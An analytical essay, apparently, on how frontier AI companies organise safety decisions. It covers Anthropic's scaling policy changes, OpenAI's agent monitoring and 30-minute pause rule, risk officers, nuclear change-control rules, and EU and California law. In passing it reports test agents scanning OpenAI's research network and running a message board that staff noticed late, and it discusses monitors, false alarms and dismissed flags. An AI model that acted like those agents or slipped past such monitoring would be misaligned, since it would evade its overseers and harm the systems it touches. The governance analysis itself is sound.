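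Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Test results had proved ambiguous, governments had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic did not cite the burden on staff, and it said it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, came closer to describing that burden in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He warned that safety staff do much of the work such policies create and can be "diverted from what should be their top priorities". He also wrote of the old policy's "daily costs", but he seems to have meant distorted plans and judgments more than hours of work.

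If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. When a rule sets the response to a finding in advance, anyone who dislikes the response has a reason to dispute the finding, and the dispute then takes up the leadership time that the rule was supposed to save.

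Ambiguous evidence prolongs such disputes. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such studies take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time they finish.

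Karnofsky's account also contains some of the best evidence that a rule can get busy people to make time for safety. Defending a model against jailbreaks required help from staff across Anthropic, including those who ran its production systems, handled customers' complaints about blocked requests and worked with outside partners. Many of them had other priorities. But the policy had made the defenses a public goal with leaders' support, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have built such strong defenses without the policy, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort.

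He was less happy with the policy's effect on security, because it drew effort toward protecting the files that contain a trained model, and perhaps away from many small, dull improvements. An advance commitment directs attention to whatever its writers thought was important, even if they were wrong.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier promises, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The change also takes more of leaders' attention, because without a fixed consequence they have to weigh each case afresh, possibly in a month when they are in court. The schedule for Risk Reports guarantees that someone will write down the dangers, but it doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will stop anything when a report's findings are bad.

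Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development under its framework. The delay is only a partial counterexample, because it lasted weeks and was also a response to the attack on Hugging Face. It fits his view that these rules work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, since the framework required safeguards that OpenAI thought it could build within a month. If the framework had required a pause of several years, OpenAI's testers might have come under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

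### Stopping when nobody is sure

Thresholds help leaders with decisions they can anticipate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also adopted a default rule that lets staff act without leaders when something unexpected happens.

At OpenAI, software now monitors agents' reasoning and actions and pages staff, day or night, about the most severe problems, such as an agent breaching a critical security boundary. The people who receive the page can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff can take either step without first contacting an executive or proving that the danger is real.

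The new rule might have stopped the hacking test on June 27. The alert that day came from a tool that detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders confirmed that the test agents were involved, so the alert was true, and the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI classed the scan as severe. But staff might still have called the alert a false alarm, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

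There is little public evidence of how well the rule works. In the episode David Robinson described in October, two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown, though the rule may not have covered that alarm. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

False alarms are the main threat to a rule like this. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 agent runs a day and one of them is dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Staff then get about 11 alerts a day, of which 10 are false. At half an hour per alert, they spend five and a half hours a day reviewing them. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, the reviews take more than 25 staff hours a day. The company then has to hire more responders, accept many needless pauses or let staff dismiss alerts quickly.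 Anthropic's overloaded reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags that spring.

OpenAI passes some of this work on to customers. A similar monitor runs on the released version of Astra, and when it pauses a task, the user may have to review what the model was doing. OpenAI warned that these pauses would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

The 30-minute rule also doesn't cover restarting a paused activity, even though OpenAI's hacking tests resumed in July before its leaders knew about the agents' message board. A stricter version would keep the activity paused until a named person had written down what caused the alert and why it would not happen again.

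The rule is easy to follow partly because pausing one test costs little. Staff who stop a launch may cost the company millions of dollars and embarrass their bosses, so a similar default for releases would need more support from senior management.

### Giving the decision to someone else

A board committee or a senior risk officer can spend time on safety decisions while the chief executive is in court. But this saves the chief executive's attention only if the committee or officer has the power to stop a release. An advisory body, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can only send a warning to someone who may be too busy to read it.

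Few companies describe a stronger role. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic documented such a position in detail, and it scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

Anthropic calls its risk executive the Responsible Scaling Officer. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, wrote that people across the company consulted the officer on decisions that could weaken its defenses against jailbreaks, and that the officer met regularly with staff from many departments. Few chief executives could do this themselves, so the job probably did increase the attention given to safety decisions. But his account covers how Anthropic coordinated its safeguards, and doesn't show what would happen if the officer wanted to stop a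 profitable launch.

A chief executive who has a risk officer may stop thinking about safety. Suppose a chief executive reviewing a model alone would catch 70% of serious problems. If an equally careful officer also reviews it independently, together they miss only 9%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each catches only 45%, together they miss about 30%, roughly as many as the chief executive would miss alone.

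Giving the officer and the chief executive different jobs might reduce this problem. The officer could judge whether the evidence is good enough and block the release if it is not. The chief executive would still have to personally write and sign a statement explaining what could go wrong and why the company is going ahead. Writing this statement takes an hour or two and is hard without reading the evidence. No AI company is known to have tested this arrangement.

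The officer also needs protection from the people whose launches he or she might block. A chief executive who can fire the officer or set the officer's bonus has not given up much control. The board could make those decisions instead, but directors get distracted too. When audit committee members had too much to do elsewhere, the quality of their companies' accounts fell, so a board committee without its own staff is a weak backup for a busy chief executive.

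The safety committee of OpenAI's board has requested two delays. This shows that directors will use such power, but it doesn't show whether the delays made any model safer.

### Reviewing a reorganization before it takes effect

British nuclear operators must consider how a reorganization could affect safety before they carry it out. Condition 36 of their site licenses, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces in full in *LC 36*, requires them to control any change to their structure or resources that may affect safety. They must classify each change by its importance for safety and document why it is safe. ONR can order an operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to continue.

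The procedure starts with a "nuclear baseline", a description of the structure, staff and skills the operator needs to run safely. When managers propose a change, they first ask how much harm it could do if planned or carried out badly. At this stage, they must not assume that their precautions will work. Their answer sets the change's category, which determines what happens next under ONR's guidance on organizational change.

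| Category | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|
| 1, such as a wholesale reorganization | The operator waits for ONR's agreement |
| 2 | The operator gives at least 20 working days' notice, and waits if ONR wants to review the change |
| 3 and 4 | The operator records the change in a register that inspectors can sample |

For a change in the top two categories, managers assess the risks of the new structure and, separately, the risks of the transition. They may also assess whether the people involved will have time for their new duties. They then draw up a plan that lists warning signs, such as overtime or a growing maintenance backlog. The board follows the change until it is complete, and someone checks afterward whether it worked. Where the stakes are high, the operator may keep the ability to reverse the change for a while.

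Changes among directors and executives count too. Replacing one person normally does not count, but several replacements in the same area do. ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which managers split a major change into small ones that each look harmless.

OpenAI would have had difficulty classifying its 2026 changes as minor under these rules. Between March and the end of July, Sam Altman handed safety and security to other executives, OpenAI merged safety with research, and three senior safety staff gave up their roles. A British inspector would probably have asked for a single review of all these changes because they affected the same work.

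The review in March would have had to consider whether Mark Chen and Greg Brockman had time for their new duties. This requirement comes closer than any other in these rules to treating management attention as a safety resource. In July, managers would have compared the new structure with a list of essential roles and unfinished tasks. That list should have included the overdue rewrite of the Preparedness Framework and named the person taking it over.

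If the merger took effect when it became public on July 10, notice would have been due by about June 12. The transition plan might have kept the departing head of safety in place until the new one was ready, and the discovery on July 5 that someone had broken into the file service would have been a good reason to postpone the change. But the review would also have taken safety leaders' time in the weeks when staff were noticing strange behavior by the test agents. The review would not obviously have changed the June 27 decision, which on-call staff made under rules unrelated to the merger.

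The evidence that these reviews work is mostly indirect. BP had a similar rule before the Texas City explosion, but its managers largely replaced the reviews with informal discussions. An operator in Britain is less likely to do that, because a regulator can check the register and stop the change. British nuclear sites have an excellent safety record, but many other rules apply to them, so nobody can say how much of the record is due to Condition 36.

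AI companies also change much faster than nuclear plants. A delay of 20 working days matters little to a reactor that will run for decades, but it is about as long as the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. ONR allows more flexible procedures for organizations that are still building their first plant, since they grow quickly and will not get everything right the first time. These procedures would suit an AI company better, and could be limited to the teams that test models, respond to incidents and advise on releases.

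### What the law requires

Legal duties are harder for companies to drop in a busy month than rules they set themselves. Two sets of rules now require or encourage frontier developers to organize how they make safety decisions.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and companies can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to define, at every level of the company, who oversees the management of severe risks, who is responsible for each risk and who independently checks the results. They also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code also covers company culture, for example by asking companies to protect employees who raise concerns.

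California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company governs its safety work, including for models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns. Its officers and directors must receive those concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter, so in most cases a concern must reach the board even if nobody chooses to escalate it.

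But a quarterly summary could have arrived too late, even if an employee had used the channel. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board in late May, and the attack was over by mid-July, less than two months later.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is easier to prove if the company promised to pause at a precise threshold than if it promised to take appropriate steps. The fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which takes in $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes.

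Both sets of rules make companies assign the responsibility and write down a process, but neither specifies what a company must do in response to a given test result. The rules help most where nobody was clearly in charge, as in OpenAI's response to its test agents, and less where leaders know about a danger and decide to go ahead.

### Procedures that use up the time they should save

The main objection to these rules is that following them also takes attention. BP's refineries had so many programs, many of them about safety, that the Baker panel feared the overload was hurting safety. Anthropic's framework reached version 3.4 (2026) on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Someone had to write and approve each revision, even if most were small.

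The queue example shows when a procedure is worth the time it takes. Leaders can settle 10 issues a week, and seven arrive. Suppose a new procedure takes up 5% of that capacity. It might settle one of the seven issues without them, as a clear threshold can, or it might settle none and only give them more to read.

| Procedure | Mean time to a decision in quiet weeks | During a dispute that takes a fifth of leaders' time |
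|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| Settles one issue in seven | 2.0 days | 4.7 days |
| Settles nothing | 2.8 days | 14 days |

The useless procedure adds only half a day in quiet weeks, so leaders might not notice the delay, but it doubles the wait during a dispute. A company that adds paperwork after each incident may therefore look well run until the next crisis.

Procedures can also replace judgment. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a British government review, the economist John Fingleton, who led it, found that the rules for nuclear power put process ahead of outcomes, so "excellent" adherence to process can excuse a poor result (Fingleton, 2025). He cited the safety case, which Google's framework also relies on. He wanted nuclear operators to return to writing safety cases for their own use rather than as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

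He blamed the problem partly on incentives, because the system punishes regulators for failures but cannot reward them for successes. A risk officer at an AI company could face the same incentive and block too much, while one who owned a lot of the company's stock might block too little.

The review is strong evidence that safety procedures can become slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that they make anyone less safe. Britain is now the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, which supports the first point. The review's task was to speed up construction without weakening safety, and it covered planning and environmental rules as well as the regulator that enforces Condition 36. The government plans to carry out the review's recommendations by the end of 2027, according to NEI Magazine's *A catalyst for change*, so the effects of lighter rules are still unknown.

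Some paperwork does help people think. When Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on its defenses against weapons-related misuse, Karnofsky found that gathering the facts in one place helped the team see where its case was weakest. Later, when colleagues wanted to loosen a safeguard, people pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. The team wrote the report partly for Anthropic's board, and used it themselves.

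A company that keeps only the procedures that have changed a decision might drop a good one. Suppose a review catches a serious problem in one launch out of 50. At the pace Robinson described, about 12 launches in three and a half years, the review would catch one every 14 or 15 years on average, and until then it would look like a waste of time. A faster test is to put a known error in a practice report and see whether anyone who signs it notices.
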